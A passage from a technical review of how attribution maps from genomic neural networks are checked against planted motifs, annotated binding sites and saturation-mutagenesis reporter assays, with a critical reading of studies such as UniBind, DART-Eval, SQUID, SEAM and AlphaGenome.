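| Linear association test | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DeepLIFT scored almost the same as integrated gradients. The maps ranked a fifth of the interacting variants in the top 1 per cent, while the linear test ranked none there, so the maps clearly contain information that the linear test misses. But integrated gradients without smoothing found recessive variants no better than chance.

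The choice of reference may explain much of the gap between the first two rows. Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype at each site. For everyone who has that genotype, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so integrated gradients give the site a score of zero however the network uses it. Only 10 to 14 per cent of people carried a copy of any given dominant variant, so its average score was bound to be low. SmoothGrad avoids these automatic zeros by moving every input slightly away from the reference, and the plain gradient avoids them because it is not multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$. If this is right, the gap reflects how often a variant occurs as much as how well a method identifies what the network uses.

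Two other tests did not use the planted variants. One added a decoy for every real site by shuffling that site's genotypes among people. The number of highly ranked decoys was then used to estimate how many highly ranked real sites were false alarms. By this estimate, 77 to 92 per cent of the real sites in the top 1 per cent were linked to height. The other test compared ten independently trained networks, whose scores for the same site typically varied by around 40 per cent of their average. On a combined measure of all three tests, the plain gradient scored highest, at 0.66. The more elaborate methods scored about 0.53 when used without SmoothGrad. They included DeepLIFT, which led the benchmark by Prakash and colleagues, so a ranking from one kind of input and reference does not carry over to another.

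Recall for interacting pairs may also be low because the network did not learn many of them. Reynolds and Pan report no test of whether it had learned each planted variant. If it had learned only a fifth of the pairs, a recall of 0.20 would be close to the best possible.

### When the network learns another rule

In any test that plants evidence in the training data, including words planted in text, the experimenter knows the rule that produced the labels, but the network may learn a different rule that also predicts them. Suppose the motifs for GATA1 and TAL1 always appear together in the positive sequences and neither appears in the negative ones. A network can then classify every sequence correctly by detecting only GATA1. A faithful attribution map of that network would highlight only GATA1, so it would miss half of the planted motifs and score lower than a map that wrongly highlights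 both.

Successes are easier to interpret than failures. If an attribution map picks out a planted motif from a random background well above chance, and loses it when the network's weights are randomised, the information almost certainly came from the network. When a map misses a motif, the method may have failed or the network may never have used the motif. Comparing several methods on the same network helps a little, because if one method finds a motif, the network probably uses it.

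A network can also seem to follow a rule that it has not learned. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) gave five genomic language models 650 artificial bacterial promoters. Some contained an AT-rich stretch that can compensate for a weakness elsewhere in the promoter. One model, HyenaDNA, gave these a significantly higher probability, which suggested that it had learned about the compensation. The study then varied the share of A and T in the background while keeping the motifs fixed. The probabilities rose steadily with that share in every model, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. All five models scored between 0.40 and 0.52 on a measure of sensitivity to the positions of the elements, where chance is 0.5. These models were trained on natural genomes, but a network trained on planted motifs could also rely on composition if the motifs changed it. This is why Prakash and colleagues matched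 the GC content of their backgrounds.

One can test whether a network uses a planted motif by deleting the motif and running the network again. This would reveal the GATA1 case, since deleting TAL1 would not change the output. If two motifs are redundant, one must also delete them together. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) groups the units of a layer and tests whether each group carries information about the label that the rest of the layer lacks, while limiting the overall risk of a false positive. Applied to activations, this test shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the network relies on it. To test reliance, the study uses relevance scores, but these come from an attribution method and so reintroduce the uncertainty that the test was meant to remove. The rule a network uses is known without inference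 only if the network was built by hand.

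## Tests against binding sites annotated in real genomes

Biologists have catalogued millions of places in real genomes where transcription factors appear to bind. A researcher can check whether an attribution map's highest peak falls on a catalogued site, and repeat the check for tens of thousands of sequences. Researchers didn't plant these sites, as they do motifs in synthetic sequences, so the quality of the ground truth depends on how biologists identified each site.

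### From a ChIP-seq peak to a binding site

Since a ChIP-seq peak is much longer than a binding site, a catalogue has to combine the binding data with a model of the motif to find the site inside the peak. Riudavets Puig, Boddie and colleagues (2021), in *UniBind*, did this for about 10,000 ChIP-seq datasets from nine species. Their software handles each dataset separately:

1. It takes the factor's position weight matrix from JASPAR, a public collection of motifs. It then adjusts the matrix until it best separates the DNA around the peak summits, where most of the sequenced fragments align, from ordinary genomic DNA with the same GC content.
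2. It scans the peaks with the adjusted matrix and looks for a zone of matches that score highly and also lie close to a summit. This zone sets the thresholds for score and distance.
3. It keeps the best match in each peak if that match falls inside the zone. Otherwise the peak gets no site.

A quality filter then drops datasets whose adjusted matrix no longer resembles the known motif, or whose sites do not cluster near the summits. About 56 million sites for 644 factors remain, and the human sites cover 6 per cent of the genome.

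Requiring a motif is sensible, since Czipa, Schiller and colleagues (2020) report in *ChIPSummitDB* that a substantial fraction of ChIP-seq regions do not contain the factor's own binding site, perhaps because the factor was attached to another protein that bound the DNA. But a site enters the catalogue only if it matches a weight matrix well, so a weak site that works only next to a partner may be missing, and a network that has correctly learned such a site will lose points for it. The catalogue also includes only sites near the summits. If the experimenter centres the input windows on the summits, a map that always peaks in the middle will therefore score better than chance.

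Some researchers instead use footprints, which are short stretches of DNA that an enzyme rarely cuts because a protein covers them. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) describes a network whose internal scores directly identify the motif copies it relies on. These copies matched independently derived footprints better than the copies found by an ordinary matrix scan with the same motifs. This suggests that such a scan, which ignores the surrounding sequence, misses some real sites and reports some false ones.

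### Binding without a visible effect

A catalogue shows where a protein binds, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes something and measures the result. Binding usually has no measurable effect on the nearby gene. In *Ubiquitous functional synergy partially explains why most transcription factor binding is non-functional*, Mateusiak, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the genes a transcription factor binds in yeast with the genes whose activity changes when the cell makes more of that factor.

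One possible explanation was that ChIP produces false peaks. Experiments that target a protein that isn't expected to bind DNA, such as green fluorescent protein, still yield thousands of them. Mateusiak and colleagues therefore mapped binding with a method that uses no antibodies, in which the bound factor inserts a small piece of marker DNA nearby. With this method, 56 of 118 factors showed a significant overlap between bound and responding genes, up from 31 with ChIP data. But even among factors with a significant overlap, the median share of bound genes that responded was only 20 per cent. For the 25 genes that each factor bound most strongly, the median was 32 per cent.

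Part of the explanation is that a factor's effect depends on which other factors are bound at the same promoter, as Mateusiak and colleagues found for 44 factors. Earlier work found the same gap between binding and response in human cells, and *A Transcription Factor-Centric View of Transcription Regulation* concludes that only a very small fraction of binding sites regulate anything in a living organism. The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks. *Decoding complexity*, a review of gene regulation in plants, points out that a factor can start transcription that then stalls, which leaves an RNA too short for the usual measurements to detect.

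A catalogue of binding sites is therefore a poor standard for checking attributions from a model of gene expression. It is better suited to a model that predicts binding, because it at least concerns the same quantity. But nobody has mutated the sites to see whether the protein still binds, so the catalogue does not establish that the annotated bases cause the protein to bind there.

### How researchers check their maps in practice

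Zhou and colleagues surveyed what researchers do with such evidence. They searched a literature database for papers from 2010 to 2025 that combine interpretable machine learning with genomics, and used a language model to extract details from all 3,575 papers. In 86 per cent of the papers, researchers relied on a single method. Researchers judged their explanations by eye in nearly half of the papers, and used indirect evidence such as ChIP-seq peaks or simple synthetic data in most of the others. Only 2.81 per cent, about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments to test an explanation. Most papers presented one to three successes, typically without disclosing whether the researchers had looked at other cases.

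The survey covers much more than attribution maps of DNA, because the search terms included "protein", "proteomics" and "attention mechanism". One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with 98 per cent of the language model's entries overall, but with 96 per cent of those for the type of validation. Laboratory tests are clearly rare, but the survey can't establish their exact share, because the 4 per cent error rate is larger than the 2.81 per cent in question.

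### An audit of five transcription factors

Zhou and colleagues ran an audit with five transcription factors to show what can go wrong. They chose CTCF and MAX as easy cases with long, clear motifs, and GATA1 as a hard case with a short, variable one. They chose SP1 and TBP to test whether a network relies on base composition, since SP1 favours GC-rich DNA and TBP favours AT-rich DNA. For each factor, they fine-tuned three genomic models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3), to distinguish ChIP-seq peaks from other genomic regions.

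They then computed maps with ISM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. LIME alters the input at random many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. The categorical Jacobian changes the base at one position and records how the model's predictions of the bases at all other positions change.

#### Agreement between the methods

The average rank correlation ranged from −0.021, between integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian, to 0.373, between ISM and LIME. These correlations are low, but there are three reasons to draw a milder conclusion from them than Zhou and colleagues do.

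A rank correlation weights all 512 bases in a window equally, and the motif covers at most 19 of them. Two methods can therefore both rank the motif highest and still correlate weakly because they rank the background differently. The overlap between each method's 20 highest-scoring positions avoids this problem. Two random sets of 20 positions share $20 \times 20 / 512 \approx 0.78$ positions on average, so the overlap expected by chance is $0.78 / (40 - 0.78) \approx 0.02$. The overlap of 0.494 between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients is about 25 times as large.

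The categorical Jacobian also differs from the other methods in that it measures how strongly the bases depend on one another in the model, whereas the others explain the prediction of binding. DNABERT-2 had barely learned its task, classifying only 58.7 per cent of the MAX sequences correctly, so there is little reason to expect maps of it to agree. The fault was probably in that training run, since Han and Kim later fine-tuned the same model for MAX and reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.95.

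#### Overlap with the annotated sites

For the comparison with biology, Zhou and colleagues took motif positions from UniBind. For an annotated motif of length $L$, they found the stretch of $L$ consecutive bases with the highest total attribution. The score $s$ is the fraction of the motif that this stretch covers.

On NTv3, the median score for CTCF was above 0.5 with every method. For GATA1 and MAX, the medians were between 0.2 and 0.4, but the categorical Jacobian scored close to zero on GATA1. All five methods failed almost completely for SP1 and TBP. Zhou and colleagues conclude that background composition distorts the explanations. They also show that a hand-picked example could easily hide this, because even for factors where most maps miss the motif, one can find a sequence where the peak is exactly on it.

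### What a random map would score

Han and Kim replied in 2026 that these scores have no clear meaning until one knows what a map without any information would get. That value follows from a short argument. A stretch of length $L$ can start at $N - L + 1$ places in a window of $N$ bases. Any given base of the motif, unless it lies close to the edge of the window, falls inside exactly $L$ of those placements. A randomly placed stretch therefore covers each base of the motif with probability

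$$\pi = \frac{L}{N - L + 1}$$

and this is also the share of the motif that it covers on average. For CTCF, with $L = 19$ and $N = 512$, the chance level is $19/494 = 0.0385$. For MAX, with $L = 10$, it is $10/503 = 0.0199$. Across 268 factors in UniBind it ranges from 0.0118 to 0.0427. A raw score of 0.04 is therefore about what chance gives for the longest motifs and more than three times chance for the shortest.

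This formula assumes that the motif can be anywhere in the window. Since real sites cluster near the centre, Han and Kim also simulated a chance level from the positions where the motifs actually start. For CTCF it is 0.0697, nearly twice as high. They then rescale the score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s - \pi}{1 - \pi}$$

For CTCF, a raw overlap of 0.586 becomes $(0.586 - 0.0697)/(1 - 0.0697) = 0.555$. The table gives the results for integrated gradients. Han and Kim repeated the fine-tuning five times for CTCF and GATA1 and three times for the others, and the last column shows the lowest and highest corrected scores from those repeats.

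| Factor | Motif length | Chance, any position | Chance, real positions | Raw overlap | Corrected | Range over repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 19 | 0.0385 | 0.0697 | 0.586 | 0.555 | 0.503 to 0.678 |
| GATA1 | 11 | 0.0219 | 0.0443 | 0.502 | 0.479 | 0.271 to 0.491 |
| MAX | 10 | 0.0199 | 0.0364 | 0.339 | 0.314 | 0.276 to 0.326 |
| SP1 | 15 | 0.0301 | 0.0478 | 0.009 | −0.041 | −0.022 to 0.001 |
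| TBP | 15 | 0.0301 | 0.0531 | 0.013 | −0.042 | −0.022 to 0.006 |

Individual sequences score close to either 0 or 1, so a mean of 0.586 for CTCF means that the map highlights the motif in roughly six sequences out of ten. Han and Kim treat the small negative values for SP1 and TBP as equivalent to chance.

#### How much the correction changes

GATA1, the hard case, now ranks second, ahead of MAX, which was supposed to be easy. GATA1 moved up mainly because its motif scored higher on the newly trained models. It is already second by raw overlap, and the correction lowers the three high scores by only 0.02 to 0.03 each. Han and Kim's conclusion that the correction overturns the published classification of the five factors therefore goes further than their table supports. MAX was also already in the same range as GATA1 in Zhou and colleagues' results.

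As a check, Han and Kim read the original scores off Zhou and colleagues' plot and divided them by the first kind of chance level. The results were 15.3 times chance for CTCF, 15.4 for MAX and 13.3 for GATA1. Multiplying these ratios by the chance levels gives raw overlaps of roughly 0.59, 0.31 and 0.29. With the same chance levels, the correction formula gives 0.57, 0.29 and 0.28. The three factors therefore score about the same if one divides by the chance level, but MAX and GATA1 score about half as much as CTCF if one subtracts it.

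The correction matters most for the lowest scores, where an apparent weak success can turn out to be below chance. SP1 and TBP scored 1.4 and 1.5 times the simple chance level in the original results, but only 0.7 and 0.8 times the chance level that allows for the motifs' positions. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing every explanation with a random baseline, but they reported their own overlap scores without one.

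#### Limits of the reply

Han and Kim examined only five factors in detail, with two model architectures and one attribution method. Their held-out data for SP1 contain just 65 annotated sequences.

The scores also vary a lot between training runs. GATA1's corrected scores were between 0.482 and 0.491 in the first three runs, which made it look like the most stable factor, but fell to 0.316 and 0.271 in two more runs, although the networks were equally accurate. The lowest score is below all three of MAX's scores, so GATA1's second place is uncertain. The division into two groups is much more certain, since the lowest score for CTCF, GATA1 or MAX in any run was 0.271 and the highest for SP1 or TBP was 0.006.

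The paper also gives two conflicting sources for its main results. The caption of the results table attributes them to Han and Kim's own models, while another caption and the list of limitations say that they were read off Zhou and colleagues' plot. The first account is better supported, because applying the simple chance level to the raw overlaps reproduces the scores from one of Han and Kim's own training runs, to three decimal places, for four of the five factors. The ranges in the last column also seem to use the simple chance level, which would explain why the corrected scores for SP1 and TBP lie outside them.

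### When a faithful map should miss the motif

Both teams found that the maps for SP1 and TBP miss the annotated motif. Zhou and colleagues consider this a failure of the explanations, but Han and Kim think the problem is with the task. They argue that if a network can recognise the positive sequences without the motif, a faithful map should not highlight it.

They propose a composition screen to run before anyone computes a map. The screen shuffles each positive sequence in a way that preserves the counts of neighbouring letter pairs but destroys the motifs. If the network scores the shuffled copies as highly as the originals, the task does not depend on the order of the bases beyond those pairs. A related check compares the network with a simple classifier that only counts short DNA words. The classifier came close to the network for SP1 and TBP but not for CTCF. The network's lead in area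 under the ROC curve was also large for GATA1 (0.24) and MAX (0.20), so ranking the factors by this lead gives the same order as ranking them by how well the maps did.

The share of G and C is not enough to solve any of these tasks. A classifier given only that share scored between 0.522 and 0.569, where 0.5 is chance. SP1 and TBP do not form the contrast that Zhou and colleagues intended, since their positive windows contain 58.0 and 58.2 per cent G and C. TBP's motif, the TATA box, is rich in A and T, but a window of 512 bases consists mostly of the surrounding promoter, which is rich in G and C. The useful clue in composition must therefore be which short sequences are common.

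This leaves a gap in Han and Kim's argument. The core of the SP1 motif, GGGCGG, is itself a six-letter word, so a classifier that counts six-letter words could succeed by counting the motif. The shuffling test does not close that gap, because shuffled positives outscored real negatives by about as much for MAX (0.69), whose motif the maps did find, as for SP1 (0.64) and TBP (0.72).

The sizes of Zhou and colleagues' datasets provide a separate argument for the same conclusion. For each factor, they list how many sequences they used and how many of those had a motif in UniBind. If half the sequences are positives, which would fit the fact that all the listed totals are even, one can calculate the highest accuracy a network could reach by calling a sequence positive only when it contained an annotated motif, and compare that with NTv3's accuracy.

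| Factor | Share of positives with an annotated motif | Best accuracy using only those motifs | Accuracy of NTv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 83% | 0.913 | 0.950 |
| GATA1 | 71% | 0.854 | 0.941 |
| MAX | 53% | 0.763 | 0.885 |
| SP1 | 23% | 0.615 | 0.872 |
| TBP | 11% | 0.553 | 0.853 |

The annotated motifs could account for nearly all of the network's success on CTCF but very little of it on TBP, so the network must recognise most TBP positives by other features. Some of these may be weaker copies of the motif that UniBind leaves out. But if the network needs other features for nine positives out of ten, it may well use the same features for the tenth, even though that one contains an annotated motif.

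The failures on SP1 and TBP are therefore weak evidence against the attribution methods. Zhou and colleagues also used deletion curves to test whether the attributions were faithful to the network, but Han and Kim dispute that test too. For the overlap test to be informative, the negative sequences would have to resemble the positives in everything except the motif, so that the network has to use the motif.

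### Motifs in genomic language models

DNABERT-2 and HyenaDNA start out as genomic language models, and biologists already know part of what such models have to learn. *DART-Eval* (Patel, Singhal and colleagues, 2024) tested six such models for known motifs before any fine-tuning. The test checks whether a model has learned a motif at all, which attribution maps depend on, but it does not use the maps themselves.

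A language model gives every sequence $x$ a probability, which one obtains by adding up the logarithms for its pieces:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid \text{context})$$

The context is everything before piece $i$ in a model that predicts the next piece, and everything around it in a model that fills in gaps. Patel and colleagues put the most typical version of each of 1,443 motifs in the middle of 100 shuffled regulatory sequences, and put a scrambled version in the same place for comparison. Counting both DNA strands gives 200 pairs per motif. A model's accuracy for a motif is the share of pairs in which it gives the real motif the higher probability, and random guessing would score 0.5. Because both versions contain the same letters, a preference for AT-rich or GC-rich DNA favors neither.

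The median accuracy ranged from 0.565 for Nucleotide Transformer to 0.645 for HyenaDNA. Some motifs scored 1, but in every model at least a quarter scored below 0.5. The lowest score for a model called Caduceus was 0.035, meaning it almost always gave the scrambled version a higher probability. A model that had learned nothing about the motif should score near 0.5, so something else must influence the probabilities. One candidate is the frequency of short sequences. For example, the pair CG is rare in the human genome, so a model may give a low probability to any motif that contains it. Similarly, some of the high scores may reflect common short sequences rather than anything the model learned about the motif.

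Patel and colleagues suggest that the models mostly learn motifs that occur often across the genome. In support of this, the same motifs tended to be easy or hard for all the models. The models did better at telling whole regulatory elements from shuffled copies, with accuracies from 0.745 to 0.971. An element contains several binding sites, so a model can recognise it having learned only some of the motifs.

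After fine-tuning, the best language models in the benchmark predicted accessibility about as well as ChromBPNet, a simpler network trained from scratch, but they were much worse at predicting how single-letter variants change it. For variants in cells from Yoruba people, the language models' best correlation with the measured effects was 0.557, compared with 0.738 for ChromBPNet. A comparison with annotated sites cannot reveal this weakness because it doesn't test the effects of changing the DNA.

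#### Matching internal features to annotations

Annotations can also help interpret a model's internal activations. In *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026) did this for a large genomic language model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features were active at transcription factor binding sites. Others matched elements of protein structure, viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes, or the boundaries between the parts of a gene that stay in the RNA and the parts the cell cuts out.

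Matches to the boundaries within a gene are stronger evidence than matches to predicted binding sites, because biologists can locate the boundaries by sequencing the gene's RNA, without any motif model. Neither kind of match shows that the neural network uses the information. Showing that would require changing the feature and seeing whether the predictions change.

Chance is also a bigger problem here than with a single attribution map, because the researcher picks the best match from thousands of features. Suppose one tested features on 200 independent pairs, as in the motif test above. A feature unrelated to the motif would usually score within about 0.035 of 0.5, but the best of 10,000 unrelated features would reach about 0.64 by chance, which is roughly HyenaDNA's median score. One can find the right chance level by shuffling the annotations and repeating the whole search.

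## Tests against saturation mutagenesis in reporter assays

Saturation mutagenesis measures, in cells, the effect of nearly every single-base change in a stretch of DNA, information that a catalogue of binding sites lacks. In silico mutagenesis uses a model to predict the effects of the same changes, so one can compare the predicted and measured effects mutation by mutation.

### How the experiment works

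Most of the comparisons below use measurements by Kircher, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Saturation mutagenesis of twenty disease-associated regulatory elements at single base-pair resolution*. They studied ten promoters and ten enhancers linked to disease, plus one enhancer that has barely changed during evolution. The elements were 187 to 601 bases long. The experiment is a massively parallel reporter assay (MPRA), which measures how strongly thousands of DNA sequences drive a reporter gene. It has five steps:

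1. The researchers copy the element with an error-prone version of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. The copies contain slightly less than one random change per 100 bases. Each copy also gets a random tag of 15 or 20 bases, which serves as its barcode.
2. They put the copies into plasmids, which are small rings of DNA, and sequence them to record which mutations go with which barcode.
3. They insert the reporter gene between the element and the barcode. When the cell copies the gene into RNA, the barcode becomes part of that RNA.
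4. They add the plasmids to about five million cells of a type in which the element is known to be active, using three separate cultures.
5. They count each barcode in the cells' RNA and in the plasmid DNA. A barcode that is more common in the RNA than its share of the DNA would suggest belongs to a copy that drives the gene strongly.

Each element had between 50,000 and 2 million tagged copies, so nearly every possible change occurred in several of them. But a copy of a 600-base element often carries several mutations at once, and a regression has to separate their effects. For barcode $j$ in one culture, it has the form

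$$\log_2 \mathrm{RNA}_j = \beta_0 + \gamma \log_2 \mathrm{DNA}_j + \sum_m \beta_m N_{jm} + \varepsilon_j$$

where $N_{jm}$ is 1 if the copy contains mutation $m$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_m$ is the measured effect of that mutation. A value of −1 means that the mutation halves expression.

Kircher and colleagues measured the effects of 31,243 mutations at 9,834 positions. Only 15 per cent of the mutations had significant effects at their strict threshold, and most of those effects were small. Significant mutations lowered expression by a median of 24 per cent or raised it by a median of 20 per cent. They cluster in short runs, as expected if they fall in binding sites. Plotted along the sequence, the measurements look much like an attribution map.

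Two common cancer mutations in the promoter of *TERT*, a gene that many cancers reactivate, create a binding site for the transcription factor GABPA. The researchers also tested whether GABPA was responsible for the mutations' effects. When they reduced the amount of GABPA in the cells and repeated the assay, both mutations had a weaker effect.

The measurements are very reliable for some elements. Kircher and colleagues built the library twice for the *LDLR* promoter and the *SORT1* enhancer, and the two sets of effects correlated at 0.97 for *LDLR* and 0.96 for *SORT1*. Results from repeat cultures agreed least for *BCL11A*, *FOXE1* and one of the two *MYC* enhancers, mainly because these elements had low baseline activity. If an element hardly drives the reporter, a mutation has little activity to remove.

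Assay noise limits the correlation that even a perfect model could reach. If two runs of an assay correlate at $\rho$, a model that predicted every true effect exactly would correlate with one run at about $\sqrt{\rho}$. For *LDLR* this limit is 0.98, so a correlation much lower than that has some cause besides noise. For an element with $\rho = 0.5$, the limit would be 0.71.

### The CAGI5 challenge

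Part of the dataset became the basis of a contest in the fifth Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI5), a community experiment in predicting the effects of genetic variants. It used nine of the promoters and five of the enhancers, and left out *BCL11A* and *FOXE1*. Entrants received the measured effects of 4,650 single-base changes and had to predict the effects of 13,186 others in the same elements.

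One of the best entries came from Kreimer, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Meta‐analysis of massively parallel reporter assays*. They described each sequence by 4,535 features, such as the frequencies of short words and the predictions of earlier neural networks, and trained ensembles of decision trees on them. They later found that predictions of effect size improved when they trained a separate model for each element. This is a reason for caution about fitted scores on this benchmark, because a model trained on some changes in an element can learn which parts of that element matter without learning anything that applies to other DNA.

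Researchers now also use the data without fitting a model to it. They use a network trained on natural DNA to predict the effect of each mutation, then correlate the predictions with the measurements.

### What a correlation with the assay measures

Since an ISM map consists of the model's own predictions, its correlation with the assay tests the model rather than ISM.

The table shows how Avsec and colleagues scored AlphaGenome on the CAGI5 data. The last column gives the square of each correlation, which estimates the share of the variance in measured effects that the predictions account for. The fitted versions use LASSO, a linear regression that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero.

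| AlphaGenome outputs | Average correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility in the matching cell type, no fitting | 0.57 | 32% |
| Accessibility in all cell types, fitted | 0.63 | 40% |
| Several types of output in all cell types, fitted | 0.65 | 42% |

The percentages are slightly too low, because the square of an average correlation is never larger than the average of the squares, but more than half of the variance is still unexplained. Some of it is noise, and some arises because accessibility differs from reporter expression. The fitted versions do better partly because the regression can learn the relationship between the two. AlphaGenome scores 0.57, about the same as two older models, ChromBPNet and an ensemble of Borzoi networks.

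This is still a large improvement on what was available in 2019. Kircher and colleagues tested existing scores against the size of the measured effects, and the best, from DeepSEA, reached an average rank correlation of only 0.22. Noise was not the main reason for the low correlations, since no score did better than 0.33 even on *SORT1*, one of the most reproducible elements.

A newer experiment shows how much the result can change when the method stays the same. *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (Salomon, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured about 39,000 naturally occurring variants in human neurons and found that only 2.6 per cent had a significant effect. AlphaGenome and Enformer, an earlier Google DeepMind model, separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. When Salomon and colleagues kept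 AlphaGenome's sequence encoder fixed and trained a new output on their own measurements, the AUROC on held-out variants rose to 0.78.

Both scores come from ISM, which runs a model on two versions of a sequence and compares the outputs. The score rose from 0.58 to 0.78 because the new output predicts the quantity that the assay measures, in the right type of cell, whereas the original score averaged predicted changes over many outputs and cell types. It would therefore have been wrong to blame ISM for the lower score.

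### Holding the model fixed

Testing an attribution method requires keeping the model and the assay the same and changing only the method. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, which introduced a method called SQUID.

SQUID treats the network as if it were the laboratory. It makes 100,000 copies of a sequence, changes each base with a probability of 10 per cent, and runs the network on every copy. It then fits a much simpler model, called a surrogate, to the results. In the basic version, every base adds a fixed amount to a hidden total $\phi$, which a curve $g$ converts into the predicted output $\hat{y}$:

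$$\phi(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{c} \theta_{l,c}\, x_{l,c}, \qquad \hat{y} = g(\phi)$$

Here $x_{l,c}$ is 1 if position $l$ has base $c$. The fitted values $\theta_{l,c}$ form the attribution map. A third component describes how widely the network's outputs scatter around the curve, and lets the scatter vary across the range.

The curve matters because binding saturates. In one sequence that Seitz and colleagues examined, almost any two mutations in the core of a site for the factor AP-1 lowered the prediction to near background, so a third could lower it only slightly further. A purely additive model fits a straight line to this pattern and gets the effects of individual mutations wrong. For a representative sequence, adding the curve to the surrogate raised the share of variance it explained in the network's outputs from 58 to 86 per cent.

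#### Results on the reporter data

Seitz and colleagues applied four attribution methods to three networks that predict accessibility, and compared the resulting maps with Kircher and colleagues' measurements for 15 loci. None of the networks was trained on reporter data. The table gives average correlations. The linear surrogate is a version of LIME and lacks SQUID's curve and its flexible treatment of scatter.

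| Network | Plain gradient | ISM | Linear surrogate | SQUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.298 | 0.450 | 0.449 | 0.480 |
| Basenji-32 | 0.273 | 0.358 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.391 |

The gap between the plain gradient and ISM is a fault of the gradient, at least for this purpose, because both columns describe the same network and the gradient poorly estimates what that network predicts when a base changes. The arbitrary constant that Majdandzic and colleagues found in DNA gradients cannot explain the poor estimates. Seitz and colleagues scored each mutation by subtracting the gradient for the original base from the gradient for the new one, which cancels the constant.

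SQUID's lead over ISM is smaller, between 0.03 and 0.05, but it was statistically significant for all three networks. This lead is more surprising, because ISM already gives the network's single-base predictions exactly, so another method can beat it only by departing from those predictions in a way that better matches the experimental measurements. Seitz and colleagues suggest that a network's output contains small, biologically meaningless fluctuations, which fitting a surrogate over many sequences smooths out. But averaging alone seems to do little, since the linear surrogate also averages over mutated sequences and barely beats ISM. Most of the gain comes with adding the curve and the treatment of scatter.

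If that explanation is right, SQUID's maps have greater biological validity than ISM's but are less faithful to how the network responds to a single mutation. That is an improvement for a geneticist who wants to know what a mutation does, but it might not be for someone auditing the network, because the fluctuations that SQUID removes are part of what the network computes. The reporter data can rank methods by biological validity, but a higher rank does not imply greater faithfulness to the network.

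The choice of network matters about as much as the choice of method. With ISM, moving from ResidualBind-32 to Enformer raises the correlation by 0.11, which is more than SQUID adds for either network. SQUID also requires more computation, using 100,000 predictions, while a complete ISM map of a 600-base element takes 1,800 for the mutated sequences.

#### Tests of consistency

The comparison with reporter data did not include DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT scores over several references. Seitz and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with SQUID in two other tests, neither of which uses measured effects of mutations.

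One test used 50 genomic sequences with the same binding site and measured how far each sequence's normalised attribution map was from the average map. On DeepSTARR, a network that predicts enhancer activity in fruit flies, SQUID's maps varied less than DeepSHAP's. They also varied less than maps from DeepLIFT and ISM on other networks. The other test compared maps before and after 200 extra rounds of training, during which the network fitted its training data almost perfectly and its accuracy on new data levelled off. SQUID's maps changed less than those from DeepSHAP, SmoothGrad or the plain gradient.

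A method that returned the same map for every input would get a perfect score on both tests.

 The reporter data are stronger evidence, because a map that is smooth but wrong would correlate poorly with the measured effects.

### How maps change when the sequence mutates

In October 2025 the same laboratory released SEAM, which compares the attribution maps of many mutated copies of one sequence. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues describe it in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*. They usually start from 100,000 copies with 10 per cent of their bases changed, compute a DeepSHAP map for each copy, group similar maps into clusters, and look for the mutations shared within each cluster.

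This can reveal effects that a map of the original sequence does not show. In the promoter of the gene *PIK3R3*, two mutations had little predicted effect separately, but together they created a motif called a CAAT box and reversed the predicted direction of transcription. The network had apparently learned that another motif, already in the original sequence, works only near a CAAT box.

SEAM also splits a map into motifs, which disappear when mutations break them, and a diffuse background that hardly changes from one mutated copy to the next. At one human promoter, the background followed local GC content. Networks trained on two different accessibility assays produced very similar backgrounds, so Seitz and colleagues think the background reflects real properties of the DNA. Single-base experiments are badly suited to checking this. One mutation changes the GC content of a 600-base element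 by less than 0.2 percentage points, so even a real effect of composition would be nearly undetectable.

SEAM can also work without a network. Seitz and colleagues computed mutation maps directly from published measurements of how strongly the mouse factor Zfp187 binds every possible eight-letter sequence, and recovered both of the protein's known ways of binding. Maps like these describe measured behavior rather than a model's predictions, but so far only for very short sequences.

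### Comparing scores between loci

The correlations above were computed separately for each element and then averaged. Multiplying all the predictions for one element by ten would not change them, so they cannot show whether a score of 0.1 means the same thing in different elements.

*Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a July preprint, compares the spread of AlphaGenome's predicted effects with the spread of the measured effects for 20,549 variants at 15 loci. The predicted effects are on the expression of each element's target gene. If the scales matched, the ratio of the two spreads would be 1 at every locus, but it ranged from 0.03 to 5.79. The table shows seven of the loci, with the distance from each element to the start of its target gene.

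| Element | Distance in bases | Predicted spread ÷ measured spread | Rank correlation within the element |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *LDLR* | 79 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| *RET* | 9,710 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| *ZFAND3* | 11,939 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| *BCL11A* | 58,414 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

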